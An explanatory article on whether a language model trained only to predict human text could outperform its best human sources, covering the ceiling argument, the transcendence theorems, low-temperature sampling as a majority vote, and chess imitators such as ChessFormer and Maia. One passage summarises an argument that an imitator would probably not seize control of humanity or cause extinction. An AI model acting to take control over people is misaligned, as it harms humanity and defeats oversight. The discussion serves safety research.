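# Can a system trained only to predict human text be superintelligent?

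## What a pure imitation oracle is

A pure imitation oracle is a computer system that learns only to predict text written by people, who then use it to answer questions. In AI safety, an oracle is a system that only answers questions. The imitation is "pure" because nobody rewards the system for good answers or filters out bad ones. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, begin their training this way, but almost all of them then go through other kinds of training. The pure version is therefore mostly theoretical, with a few small real examples.

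The theory matters because of a common argument, here called the ceiling argument, that a system copying people can never do better than the best of them. If the argument is right, a pure imitation oracle might be very useful but could not be superintelligent, which here means roughly far better than people at nearly everything. Whether the argument is right depends on what the system learns and how its users get answers from it.

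### Learning to predict the next token

A language model works on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. Given the tokens so far, the network outputs a probability for every token that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) includes an example with a vocabulary of only four words. After "So long and thanks for", the example network gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

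These one-step probabilities fix the probability of any whole text. By the chain rule of probability, it is the product of the probabilities of the single tokens, each taken given everything before it:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The rule is exact, and it is the only practical way to write down such a distribution, because there are far too many possible texts to list. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, counts roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of a hundred tokens.

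Training scores each prediction, usually with cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. If the next word in the example is "all", the loss is 0.82 (in natural logarithms); if it is "that", the loss is 2.53. The training program averages this loss over a very large collection of text and adjusts the network's parameters step by step to lower the average. Nobody grades a whole answer during training, and the network's outputs don't affect what it reads next, because at every position it receives the real text so far rather than its own earlier guesses.

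The best strategy under this score is to match the true frequencies. Suppose that 70 per cent of the people who write down an answer to a question give the right one, and the other 30 per cent repeat a popular mistake. A network that puts 0.7 on the right answer has an expected loss of 0.7 × (−ln 0.7) + 0.3 × (−ln 0.3), or 0.61. Raising the 0.7 to 0.9 increases the expected loss to 0.76, because the loss is much larger when the mistake appears, and raising it to 0.99 increases the expected loss to 1.39. The minimum is at exactly 0.7. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. Even a network with perfect information about which answer is right would lower its loss by keeping 30 per cent on the mistake. As Aboulalaâ puts it, no term in the objective refers to the world. Training on this loss favours plausible text, and favours true text only to the extent that people write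 the truth.

The general result is similar. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) splits the expected loss into two parts. One is the entropy of the text, the uncertainty that remains even for a reader who knows all the true probabilities. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a penalty for the gap between the network's distribution and the true one, which is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. Because entropy is a property of the text, no network of any size can have an expected loss below it.

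People differ, and the true distribution is therefore a blend of many writers. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, treat the training data as the work of k experts, each of whom answers a question x according to a personal distribution fᵢ(y | x). The predictor with the lowest possible loss is then their plain average:

f̄(y | x) = (1/k) × [f₁(y | x) + … + fₖ(y | x)]

They assume that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. In real text, the likely writer depends on the context. Cardiologists, for example, write most of the text that looks like a cardiology paper. The mixture is an average of the sources' predictions, weighted by how likely each source is to be the one writing. Changing the prompt changes the weights and therefore the prediction, which is what conditioning means.

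### From predictions to answers

To get an answer from the network's probability distribution, the user writes a text that an answer would naturally continue, such as a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species* followed by "A:". A program draws one token at random according to the network's probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end of the text. In this example, which comes from Jurafsky and Martin, "Charles" is a likely first token, and after it is appended, "Darwin" is the likely next one.

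By the chain rule, a text generated this way is an exact random draw from the network's distribution over whole texts. If that distribution gives a popular mistake a 30 per cent probability, about three answers in ten will contain it.

Plain sampling can also draw tokens that make no sense in the context. Aboulalaâ supposes that such tokens have a combined probability of 3 per cent at each step. Over 500 tokens the program is then almost certain to draw at least one, and the text that follows builds on it. Operators therefore adjust the distribution before drawing. The best-known setting is temperature, T. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. In the four-word example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. A temperature of 1 leaves the learned distribution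 unchanged, and near 0 the program almost always picks the most likely token. Many operators also keep only the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches, say, 95 per cent.

### What "the model" can mean

Claims about what "the model" can do often conflate different objects, and someone may prove something about one object and draw a conclusion about another.

The *ideal predictor* is the true conditional distribution for every context, and it exists only in theory. It is more than a table of frequencies in the training data, because such a table would give probability zero to every text that nobody has written yet. Its correct output after a prompt that no person would ever write is partly a matter of definition, and some arguments about superhuman answers depend on such prompts.

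The *trained network* approximates the ideal predictor with a finite number of parameters and a finite amount of data. It makes errors that the ideal predictor would not, including some that no human writer would make. Some of its differences from the ideal predictor could be improvements, since a network too small to learn every writer's particular mistakes may reproduce fewer of them.

The *deployed system* is the network together with the prompt, the sampling rule and any surrounding program. Its score can change a lot even if the network doesn't. For example, if the question from the earlier example has a one-token answer, a network that predicts the answer frequencies perfectly gets it right seven times in ten at temperature 1 and every time near temperature 0.

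### Predictor, imitator, simulator

Next-token training produces a predictor, which succeeds when it gives high probability to what the source actually wrote, whereas an imitator only needs output that could pass for the source's. Anyone can make up a plausible telephone number, but it is much harder to predict a stranger's real one. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, draws this distinction for GPT, OpenAI's family of language models, and argues that prediction is the harder task. The word "imitation" in "pure imitation oracle" describes where the training signal comes from, and should not be used to judge how capable the resulting system can be.

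The pseudonymous writer janus proposed another term, "simulator", in the essay *Simulators* (2022). On this view, the network resembles a law of motion for text. Each run of the sampling loop produces a scene or character, which is distinct from the network that generates it. The same network will continue a chemist's lecture notes or a crank's pamphlet, each at the level of competence that fits the text. A comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* reconciles the two terms by calling the network alone a predictor and the network inside a sampling loop a simulator.

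A test measures the performance of the character that the prompt leads the network to simulate. A poor answer does not by itself show that the network lacks the ability, because the network may be accurately simulating a weak student.

### The conditions of purity

An imitation oracle is pure if it learns only from human text, its training uses no reward, and no outside scorer chooses among its outputs when it answers. Adding another procedure keeps the oracle pure as long as the procedure brings in no information from outside the human text.

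Lowering the temperature lets in none. The formula uses the network's own probabilities and nothing else, and the training stays as it was, although the answers no longer match the frequencies with which people give them. Reward training is different. In the usual form, which penalises the network for moving far from its starting point, Aboulalaâ gives the optimum as

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r/β)

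where r is the reward for the answer and β the strength of the penalty. Take two answers that start out equally likely and differ by one point of reward. At β = 0.5 they end up with odds of about 7.4 to 1, and nothing in the human text had to favour either of them.

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the network and keeps the one that a scorer rates highest. This does not change the network, but the scorer adds outside information when it selects the answer. If the scorer is a program that checks proofs, the selection depends on the result of a check that may appear nowhere in the training data.

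Instruction tuning is a less obvious case. It trains the network on instructions paired with suitable responses, again with cross-entropy loss. If people wrote the responses, the system is still a pure imitation oracle, though it is no longer a base model, which is a network that has had only next-token training. If another model wrote the responses, the system is no longer trained only on human text.

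| Procedure | Is the training still pure? | Is the answering still pure? |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the prompt | Yes | Yes |
| Lowering the temperature or cutting the tail | Yes | Yes |
| Further training on responses that people wrote | Yes | Yes |
| Training on text from other models | No | Yes |
| Best-of-n with an outside scorer | Yes | No |
| Training on rewards or on preferences between answers | No | Yes |

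"Human text" here includes records of things that people did not think up and could not have produced unaided, such as tables of measurements, share prices, the results sections of scientific papers, and the moves of games between chess engines. These records count because any realistic collection of human writing is full of them. They complicate the idea of copying people, since a network that learned engine-level chess from published engine games would beat every human player without playing better than the engines it copied.

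Real systems that come close to purity are small. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a base model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, when no computer could have written any of it. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) ranks talkie among the largest models of this kind. The filter for later material still let some through, and the model learned details about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Software transcribed the old pages, often badly, so the model also learned to predict transcription errors.

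The chat version of talkie is clearly not a pure imitation oracle. Levine and colleagues first trained it on human text, using question-and-answer pairs drawn from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then trained it on preferences between its own answers, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, and finished with synthetic conversations between talkie and another Claude model. The judge's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5, but the training seems to have made the model worse at prediction. On text from before the cutoff date, *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports a loss of 1.138 bits per byte for the base version and 1.320 for the chat version, where lower is better.

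A network of talkie's size is far from the ideal predictor, so it can show only a limited amount about the general question. If talkie fails at something, it may well be because it only approximates that predictor.

The leading systems of 2026 don't help here either, because they are very capable but not pure. Anthropic lists synthetic data among the training material for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Jurafsky and Martin describe reward-based training, typically reinforcement learning (RL), as the standard last stage for language models, which raises the probability of outputs that earn a reward, whoever or whatever produced them. In one of its 2026 system cards, Anthropic reports large-scale monitoring of a model's internal activity on RL transcripts. When such a system does something that no person has managed, as with the mathematical proofs of 2026, we can't tell from the result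 how much imitation contributed. It may have contributed a great deal, since RL starts from a network trained to predict.

A user also cannot recover a pure oracle by telling a current system to act like one. *Time Machine Experiments* points out that telling a modern model to behave as if its knowledge ended earlier does not reliably remove what it learned later. The effects of reward training are probably no easier to remove with a prompt.

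### A scale of comparison

"Better than people" means little until someone names the people. The comparisons that matter for the ceiling argument run roughly from weak to strong:

1. **Better than the average source.** The system scores above the mean of the people whose text it learned from.
2. **Better than the author it imitates.** Given a prompt in the name of a particular mathematician, the system does better mathematics than that mathematician.
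3. **Better than every single source on a test.** Zhang and colleagues call this transcendence and define it by average score: the system's average over the test questions exceeds that of the best individual source.
4. **Better than the best human in each field.** The system outplays the best chess player and also out-argues the best lawyer, and so on through the fields.
5. **Better than humanity working together.** The opponent is now the whole of science and industry, with its division of labour, its instruments and its years of accumulated work.

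The gap between levels 3 and 4 is wide. Suppose three specialists each score 90 in their own field and 20 in the other two, for an average of 43. A system that scores 60 in all three fields has a higher average than any of them, but trails the specialist in each field by 30 points. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, observe that language models show capabilities "beyond the scope of any one person", but a system can have this kind of breadth without being the best in any field.

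The levels are not strictly ordered. A model can easily beat the author it imitates if that author is poor, and one trained only on schoolchildren's essays could surpass every source and still be a mediocre essayist. Conversely, a model whose training data includes chess engine games can defeat every human at chess while remaining weaker than its best source. Definitions of superintelligence mostly concern levels 4 and 5, but the ceiling argument, if it holds, already rules out level 3.

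## The argument that an imitator cannot beat its best source

Most people expect a copy to be at best as good as the original, and many machine learning researchers do too. According to the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), an imitating agent is "not in general intended to outperform the expert". Silver and Sutton (2025), both known for their work on reinforcement learning, go further in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They write that imitating people, on its own, "likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" in many important fields. Silver is now a cofounder of Ineffable Intelligence, a startup valued at $5 billion. The company wants to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026).

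Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, found surprisingly little discussion of why an imitator should be unable to beat its best source. A year later, Zhang and colleagues proved a version of this argument as a theorem, so we can see what it depends on.

### The premises

The argument has five premises:

1. Training makes the model match the mixture of its sources.
2. Every source is equally likely to have answered any given question.
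3. The model's output is a plain sample from the mixture, at temperature 1.
4. The test questions resemble the training questions.
5. Nothing outside the model chooses among its outputs.

The conclusion is that the model's expected score is at most that of its best source.

As before, fᵢ(y | x) is the probability that expert i, one of k, gives answer y to question x. The training questions come from a distribution p that gives every possible question some probability above zero, and a randomly chosen expert answers each one. A reward function r(x, y) assigns a number to every answer. In a quiz it could be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and in chess it could be the chance of winning after a given move. The expected reward of a predictor f on question x is

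rₓ(f) = Σ f(y | x) × r(x, y), summed over all answers y

and its score R(f) is the average of rₓ(f) over the test questions. If f̂ is the predictor with the lowest possible cross-entropy loss, transcendence means that

R(f̂) > max R(fᵢ), the maximum taken over all experts i

The best expert here is the one with the highest average score over the whole test. Cunningham also defines a stricter standard, "super-strong" superhuman performance, which compares the computer with the best human on each question separately. Meeting this standard is at least as hard as beating the best expert overall, so a proof that rules out transcendence also rules out super-strong performance.

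### The proof

Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the predictor equals the mixture, so f̂ = f̄. The rest takes one line:

R(f̂) = R(f̄) = (1/k) × [R(f₁) + … + R(fₖ)] ≤ max R(fᵢ)

The middle step works because expected reward is a sum of probabilities multiplied by fixed numbers, so averaging the experts' probabilities also averages their expected rewards. The last step holds because an average cannot exceed the largest value being averaged. Zhang and colleagues call the result Proposition 1.

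Taking a plain sample from the mixture is equivalent to picking an author at random and letting that author answer. This would not be expected to beat the best author in the long run. The equivalence also holds for long answers, because sampling token by token samples exactly from the distribution over whole texts.

Suppose three authors answer a question correctly with probabilities 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. A sample from an equal mixture of the three is correct with probability (0.6 + 0.5 + 0.4)/3, or 0.5, which is worse than the best author and no better than the middle one.

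The ceiling argument therefore proves a stricter limit than its name suggests. Under these premises, the imitator only equals the *average* source, so it matches the best one only if all the sources are equally good. With 999 authors who are right half the time and one who is right 95 per cent of the time, it scores 50.045 per cent. A larger network or more data would not help, since they only bring the model closer to a mixture whose score is already fixed.

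An experiment by Abreu and colleagues fits this prediction. They made up facts about fictional entities, so that no language model could already know them, and gave each simulated expert a copy with a set share of the facts correct. In the rest, they replaced the correct entity with a wrong one of the same type, such as one country for another. A program turned these copies into ten million short paragraphs, on which they trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. At temperature 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to the share of facts that each expert knew. All the experts were equally good, so the experiment supports the claim that an imitator can't beat its best source, but it can't show whether a model with unequal sources falls to their average.

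Cohen and Hutter (2025) use the same reasoning in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* to argue that an advanced program trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people with such control would accept extinction. A program that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be imitating people very poorly.

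Proposition 1 gives a formal version of this argument if r is 1 for a catastrophic action and 0 for any other. The mixture's probability of taking a catastrophic action is then the average of the sources' probabilities, which is zero if no source would ever take one. This argument is stronger than the one about ability in one respect, because lowering the temperature cannot raise a probability of exactly zero. It is more vulnerable in situations that no source has faced, because the data do not determine what a faithful imitation would do in them.

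### Averaging probabilities and averaging answers

The word "average" can mislead here, because the model averages probabilities, not answers. If half the authors answer a question with 2 and the other half with 10, the mixture gives each answer a probability of 0.5, so a sample will be either 2 or 10, never 6.

Cunningham's formal model uses the other kind of averaging. Its answers are numbers, and when people's answers are noisy the computer gives their average, so it would answer 6. The squared error of an average answer can never exceed the average squared error of the individual answers. How much this helps depends on the truth:

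| True answer | Squared errors of the two groups | Squared error of the average answer, 6 | Expected squared error of a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16 and 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 2 | 0 and 64 | 16 | 32 |

If the truth is 6, the average answer is better than every author's. If the truth is 2, the average answer is better than the typical author's but worse than the answer given by the half who were right. In both cases, the sample does exactly as well as the authors do on average, as Proposition 1 implies.

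The difference comes from the training loss. A program that learns numerical answers by minimising squared error outputs their average. A language model is trained with cross-entropy loss, which treats "2" and "10" as separate tokens, so predicting a number between them does not reduce the loss. Cunningham's result about noisy answers therefore does not apply to plain samples from a language model. A user could still draw many samples and compute their mean, but that mean would not be a plain sample.

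### Why a real network may do worse

Zhang and colleagues assume a learner that has unlimited data and can choose any function. A real network only approximates the mixture of its sources. Some of its errors may help, but others can make it perform much worse than its sources.

One reason an imitator can fall short of its source is that people know more than they write down. In Cunningham's model, a computer given only some of a person's observations matches the person on the recorded questions but does worse on average on the rest, because it has to extrapolate from fewer observations. Errors can also build up over long outputs, a problem familiar from robotics systems that directly copy an expert's actions (behavioural cloning). A small error leads the imitator into a situation the expert would have avoided. The training data contain few examples of how to continue from there, so the next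 error becomes more likely.

Arbital's *Against mimicry*, an essay from Paul Christiano's blog on controlling AI, gives an extreme case. It describes a "copycat", a system that predicts what its user would do and does it. In the example, the user tries to stack blocks and succeeds 95 per cent of the time, in about three seconds. The other 5 per cent of the time, the pile collapses. The robot imitating the user can also stack the blocks, but needs ten seconds. It can knock them over just as the user does.

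Suppose a robot that can stack objects only slowly is trained to imitate a human who stacks them quickly and succeeds 95 per cent of the time. By many natural measures of similarity, the robot's best imitation is to fail every time, even though it is capable of the task. The human never stacks slowly and successfully, so a loss such as cross-entropy gives no credit for any probability placed on doing so. The only human behaviour the robot can reproduce is making piles that collapse. A language model could go wrong in a similar way if it cannot reproduce a mathematician's correct proofs but can easily reproduce the style of the failed ones.

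### What the theorem leaves open

The proof is valid, so anyone who thinks a pure imitation oracle could beat its best source has to reject a premise or show that the best source is more capable than it appears.

The proof assumes that every source is equally likely to answer, but a weaker assumption is enough. If one author writes 70 per cent of all answers, the model's score is still a weighted average of the authors' scores, so it cannot exceed the highest. With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the three authors in the earlier example give a score of 0.56, which is below the best author's 0.6. The proof fails only when the weights change from question to question, as they do in real text. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that transcendence may then be possible even with plain sampling.

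The requirement that test questions resemble training questions is also fairly loose. The test can contain questions in any proportions, as long as each one had some chance of appearing in training. For a question that had no chance of appearing, the training loss does not determine the answer, and two predictors with the same perfect loss could respond differently. In practice, new questions arise quickly. In the chess games Zhang and colleagues used to train their models, most positions after about move 15 are unlikely to have occurred before. On new questions, a model may combine what different authors knew, or it may fail, and Proposition 1 does not cover either outcome.

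Silver and Sutton's pessimism mostly concerns such new territory. They argue that existing human data cannot capture new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs because these lie beyond current human understanding. They imagine an agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago, which might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago, which might have used Newton's mechanics. People moved past each way of thinking by running experiments and revising their ideas.

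They also cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs and generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. These examples are good evidence that experiments and rewards can take a system beyond its data, but weaker evidence that nothing else can, because neither includes a comparison with an ideal predictor trained on the same records. Proposition 1 cannot establish the claim about new discoveries, which needs a separate argument.

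The first premise is false if the system is trained with rewards, and the fifth is false if it uses an outside scorer. In either case, the system is no longer a pure imitation oracle.

One can also accept all five premises and still expect impressive performance, because the ceiling may be higher than it appears. The theorem compares the model with what its sources *wrote*, and they may have had help in writing it that the model lacks. For example, an astronomer can record where Venus stood last night by looking at the sky, but a model that predicts the record from the date alone has to work out the position some other way. If it matches the astronomer's accuracy, it is doing something the astronomer may be unable to do unaided.

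Plain sampling is the easiest premise to give up, because a user can lower the temperature without further training. Zhang and colleagues illustrate what this could achieve with two experts who tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each expert gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60 per cent, but the two experts' wrong answers differ. Plain sampling from an equal mixture of the two still gives the right answer only 40 per cent of the time, but it gives each wrong answer just 30 per cent of the time. The right answer is now the most likely one, although neither expert preferred it.

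## Taking the most likely answer: how a majority vote removes errors

In the example of the two experts who make different mistakes, the right answer is the most probable output of their mixture, called the mode. A user who always takes the mode is therefore right every time, although each expert is right only 40 per cent of the time.

Taking the oracle's most likely answer, or mode, keeps the oracle pure and drops only the assumption that the output is a plain sample. The calculation covers a single decision, such as a one-word answer or a chess move, but not the mode of a whole text.

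### From temperature to the mode

Lowering the temperature leads gradually from plain sampling to the mode. In symbols, the rule for temperature T gives an answer y with learned probability p(y) the new probability

p(y)^(1/T) / Σ p(z)^(1/T), summed over all answers z

This raises the odds between any two answers to the power 1/T. In the example, the right answer's odds against either wrong one are 4 to 3 at temperature 1 (0.4 against 0.3), 16 to 9 at 0.5 and about 18 to 1 at 0.1. Its probability rises from 40 per cent to 47 and then 90. Lowering the temperature never changes the order of the answers from most to least likely.

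Zhang and colleagues use a different formula in their proofs. They give each answer a weight of exp(p(y)/T), so the relative weight of two answers depends on the difference between their probabilities instead of the ratio. Even at temperature 1, this changes the learned distribution, and in the example it lowers the right answer from 40 to 36 per cent. As the temperature approaches zero, both formulas move all the probability to the mode, so the results about very low temperatures hold for either. Their experiments treat temperature 1 as the original distribution, which fits the standard formula.

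### Why the mode acts as a vote

Suppose every source has one fixed answer to a question. The mixture then gives each answer a probability equal to the share of sources that give it, so the mode is the answer with the most votes, even without a majority.

Sources who are unsure split their votes. In the two-expert example, an ordinary vote would fail because each expert's favourite answer is wrong. But both experts also put 40 per cent on the truth, and it is the only answer they both give any weight, so the mode is right. The mixture therefore works like a poll of a large crowd in which half the people behave like one expert and half like the other.

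In a blog post about their paper, Zhang and colleagues imagine a chess game between Shannon, a decent player rated 1400, and Ben, who has never played. They are in an auditorium full of players rated 1000 who want Ben to win and who all shout out a move before each of his turns. If Ben always plays the loudest suggestion, he avoids most blunders, because usually only some of the audience will have overlooked the danger. This method fails when most of them overlook the same danger.

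### When the mode beats the best source

Zhang and colleagues prove three results about when this works. They show in Proposition 2 that if always taking the mode scores higher than the best expert, then so does sampling at every temperature below some threshold. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches always taking the mode, so its expected score approaches the mode's score. If the mode's score is strictly above the best expert's, the expected score is too once the temperature is low enough. The converse also holds, so if the mode does not beat the best expert, there is no such threshold.

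The result is about temperatures near zero, but the best temperature may be higher. Suppose a popular wrong answer has a probability of 0.35, the right answer has 0.33, and 32 other wrong answers have 0.01 each. At a temperature of 0.5, those 32 answers almost disappear and the right answer rises to 0.46. As the temperature approaches zero, the right answer's probability falls towards zero, because the popular wrong answer started out slightly more likely.

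Proposition 3 needs only one expert, who knows the right answer to every question but with probability ρ picks at random from all m possible answers. The right answer then has a probability of 1 − ρ + ρ/m and each wrong answer has ρ/m, so the right answer is the most likely one for any ρ below 1. In a chess position with 40 legal moves, one of them best, an expert who moves at random 90 per cent of the time plays the best move with a probability of 0.1225 and each other move with a probability of 0.0225. An ideal predictor of this expert that always chose the most likely move would play perfectly. A predictor can therefore beat its source without a crowd of different people, because one person's random errors also cancel out.

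Proposition 4 divides the questions into k fields and gives each field one specialist, who is always right in that field and guesses at random in the others. With ten fields and four possible answers per question, the right answer gets a probability of 0.1 from the field's specialist and 0.9 × 0.25 from the other nine, for a total of 0.325. Each wrong answer gets 0.225. On a test spread evenly over the fields, every specialist scores 32.5 per cent, while always choosing the most likely answer scores 100 per cent. The only condition on the test is that it includes questions from at least two fields, since otherwise one specialist might already have a perfect score.

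Both proofs assume that people who don't know the answer guess evenly among the options. Suppose the nine outsiders instead share a fairly mild bias, putting 40 per cent on the same wrong answer and 20 per cent on each of the others. The wrong answer then gets 0.36 and the right one 0.28, so the outsiders outvote the specialist.

### Shared mistakes survive the vote

Consider a test of 100 questions with two possible answers each. On 80 of them, the truth has 60 per cent of the probability. On the other 20, a shared misconception has 60 per cent and the truth has 40. The expected scores are:

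| Temperature | Right on the 80 ordinary questions | Right on the 20 with a shared misconception | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain sample) | 48 | 8 | 56 |
| 0.5 | 55.4 | 6.2 | 61.5 |
| 0.1 | 78.6 | 0.3 | 79 |
| Near 0 (mode) | 80 | 0 | 80 |

Taking the mode gains 24 points overall, but it gives the wrong answer to every question with a shared misconception. A larger network or more text from the same kind of people would not help, because the misconception is the most common answer. The benefit depends on how many such questions there are. If they made up more than half the test, the mode would score lower than a plain sample.

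A score of 80 also doesn't guarantee that the system beats its best source. It does if the sources are all alike, because each then scores 56, but not if one of them recognizes the misconceptions and scores 90.

A small correlation between errors is enough to cause this. In the example, the correlation between any two sources over the whole test is only about 0.026. The sources are right 56 per cent of the time on average, but their majority can't be right more than 80 per cent of the time. If 1,001 people were each right 56 per cent of the time and made their mistakes independently, their majority would be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

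*Odds Law* (2026) proves the general result for voters whose errors have shared causes. As the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the share of situations in which a typical voter is more likely to be wrong than right, which here is 20 per cent. The formula behind it gives the variance of the vote share, and *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives it too. For n voters, each right with probability p and with correlation γ between them, the variance is

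p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (n − 1)γ]

With independent voters, the variance shrinks towards zero as n grows, but with correlated voters it shrinks only towards p(1 − p)γ. A correlated crowd therefore never reduces the variance more than 1/γ independent voters would. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand people reduce it about as much as ten independent voters. In the 100-question example, no number of people reduces it as much as 40 independent voters would.

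How much an oracle can gain by taking the most likely answer therefore depends on how far people's mistakes are random rather than shared. Chess is a good place to measure this, because there are records of an enormous number of human moves and programs that can judge each one.

### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues trained several transformers, the type of network used in language models, with 50 million parameters each. The data came from about a billion games that people played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. For each model, they kept only games between players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500, and they named the models ChessFormer 1000, 1300 and 1500. The average player is rated around 1500, so the first two models saw only below-average play.

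The networks read games as plain text, one character at a time, and learned to predict the next character. They never saw a board, the rules or the players' ratings. They could produce illegal moves, and a network that failed to produce a legal one in five attempts lost the game. To measure playing strength, the researchers had each network play 300 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, 100 at each of three difficulty levels. The researchers had first rated those levels in games against bots that play like people.

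At a temperature of 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 reached a rating of about 1450 and ChessFormer 1300 reached roughly 1500. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated 1450 would score about 93 per cent against a player rated 1000. Both models exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. ChessFormer 1500 did not exceed its cap at any temperature.

The average move improved less than might be expected from this jump in rating. The researchers took 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 had played at temperature 0.001 against the weakest Stockfish level. For every move, they drew 100 alternatives from the same network at temperature 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each. The low temperature raised the average chance from 37.8 to 39.95 per cent, and the share of moves that matched the one Stockfish ranked first from 22.6 to 29.6 per cent.

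Most of the gain came from a small number of positions, with gains of more than 5 points in some of them. In one published example, White has pinned a black rook against the queen, and every move but one loses a lot of material. As the temperature falls, the network converges on the move that avoids this loss. A weak player may play reasonably for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder, so a system that avoids some of these blunders can win many more games while playing ordinary moves the rest of the time.

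The researchers suggest that ChessFormer 1500 gained nothing because its sources were too similar. They think a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. To test this, they sampled a million games from each dataset and calculated the entropy of players' choices in each position with more than 100 recorded moves. They scaled it so that 0 means everyone plays the same move and 1 means all legal moves are equally common. Average entropy was highest in the data capped at 1000, lower at 1300 and lowest at 1500.

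This fits the explanation but does not establish it. Entropy also counts variety among equally good moves, which doesn't cancel errors. Positions from the middle of a game almost never recur, so the measurement leaves out most of the positions where games are decided. All three models ended up near 1500, so a simpler explanation could be that a network of this size can't play much better than that from text alone. In that case, ChessFormer 1500 failed to improve because the network was too weak, and its sources may have been diverse enough.

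Two smaller tests support the main result. In the first, the researchers trained a simple classifier on labels from five simulated experts, each using a slightly distorted version of the correct rule. At low temperatures, the classifier beat the best expert, provided the distortions were large enough to make the experts disagree. In the second, the researchers gave reading-comprehension questions to language models with between 163 million and 7 billion parameters, and the models did better at lower temperatures. This shows that choosing the most likely answer removes errors in ordinary language, but the test did not compare the models with the people who wrote their training data.

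### Maia and later imitators

The idea for the experiment came from Maia, an older chess program introduced in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020). Maia is a set of nine networks that predict human moves. Each was trained on 12 million Lichess games between players in one 100-point rating band, with the bands starting at ratings from 1100 to 1900. Maia always plays the move it predicts is most likely and does not search ahead, so it relies on imitation alone.

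Three of the networks play on Lichess as bots. The profile pages of Lichess' *maia1*, *maia5* and *maia9* have shown these ratings:

| Bot | Players it learned from | Its own rating |
|---|---|---|
| maia1 | 1100–1199 | 1432 in blitz, 1513 in rapid, 1582 in classical games |
| maia5 | 1500–1599 | 1657 in bullet, 1662 in rapid games |
| maia9 | 1900–1999 | 1611 in blitz games |

The weakest bot is at least 230 points better than anyone in its band. The middle one is slightly better than its band, and the strongest is almost 300 points worse. These ratings are rough, since they come from different speeds of play and from whoever chose to challenge the bots. But *Testing Maia's Puzzle Performance*, an independent test by the Lichess blogger jk_182, found a similar pattern when it ran three of the networks on 20,552 chess puzzles. When only complete solutions counted, the networks trained on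 1100-, 1500- and 1900-rated players performed at ratings of 1336, 1362 and 1363. In most positions they either all found the right move or all made a mistake.

Maia's developers, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, explain the first bot's strength in the same way as Zhang and colleagues. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, they compare playing the bot to facing "a committee of 1100-rated players" whose individual oddities average out. They add that it still makes plenty of human-like blunders.

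Those blunders show how much of human error is shared. When a person makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen where the opponent can take it for nothing, Maia's most likely move is that exact blunder more than a quarter of the time. In all these positions, taking the most likely move repeats the mistake. No model could have predicted the mistakes if weak players simply mixed good moves with random ones, as the University of Toronto CSSLab (2020), the group behind Maia, had thought possible. The networks' agreement with each other also suggests that errors are shared. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that any two of the Maias they compared choose the same move in 65 to 79 per cent of positions, even though they learned from players of different skill.

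The strongest bot plays far worse than the players it copies, but shared errors probably aren't the reason. Strong players calculate several moves ahead, and a network that answers in one pass may not be able to reproduce the result. Its most likely move can then be worse than the move those players choose most often.

Newer imitators are much stronger but run into a similar problem. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a network called Allie on 91 million games from players of all skill levels, with the players' ratings as part of the input. They tested several versions of Allie, along with Maia, in 7,483 games against people on Lichess. Against opponents rated 2500, roughly the level of a grandmaster, Allie performed at 2136 when it sampled its moves and at 2260 when it always played the most likely one. Playing the most likely move therefore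 added about 120 points but left Allie 240 points short of the players it was imitating. Allie closed the gap only when it searched through future moves, which brought it to 2528. Its results do show that 1500 is not a general limit for networks that don't search.

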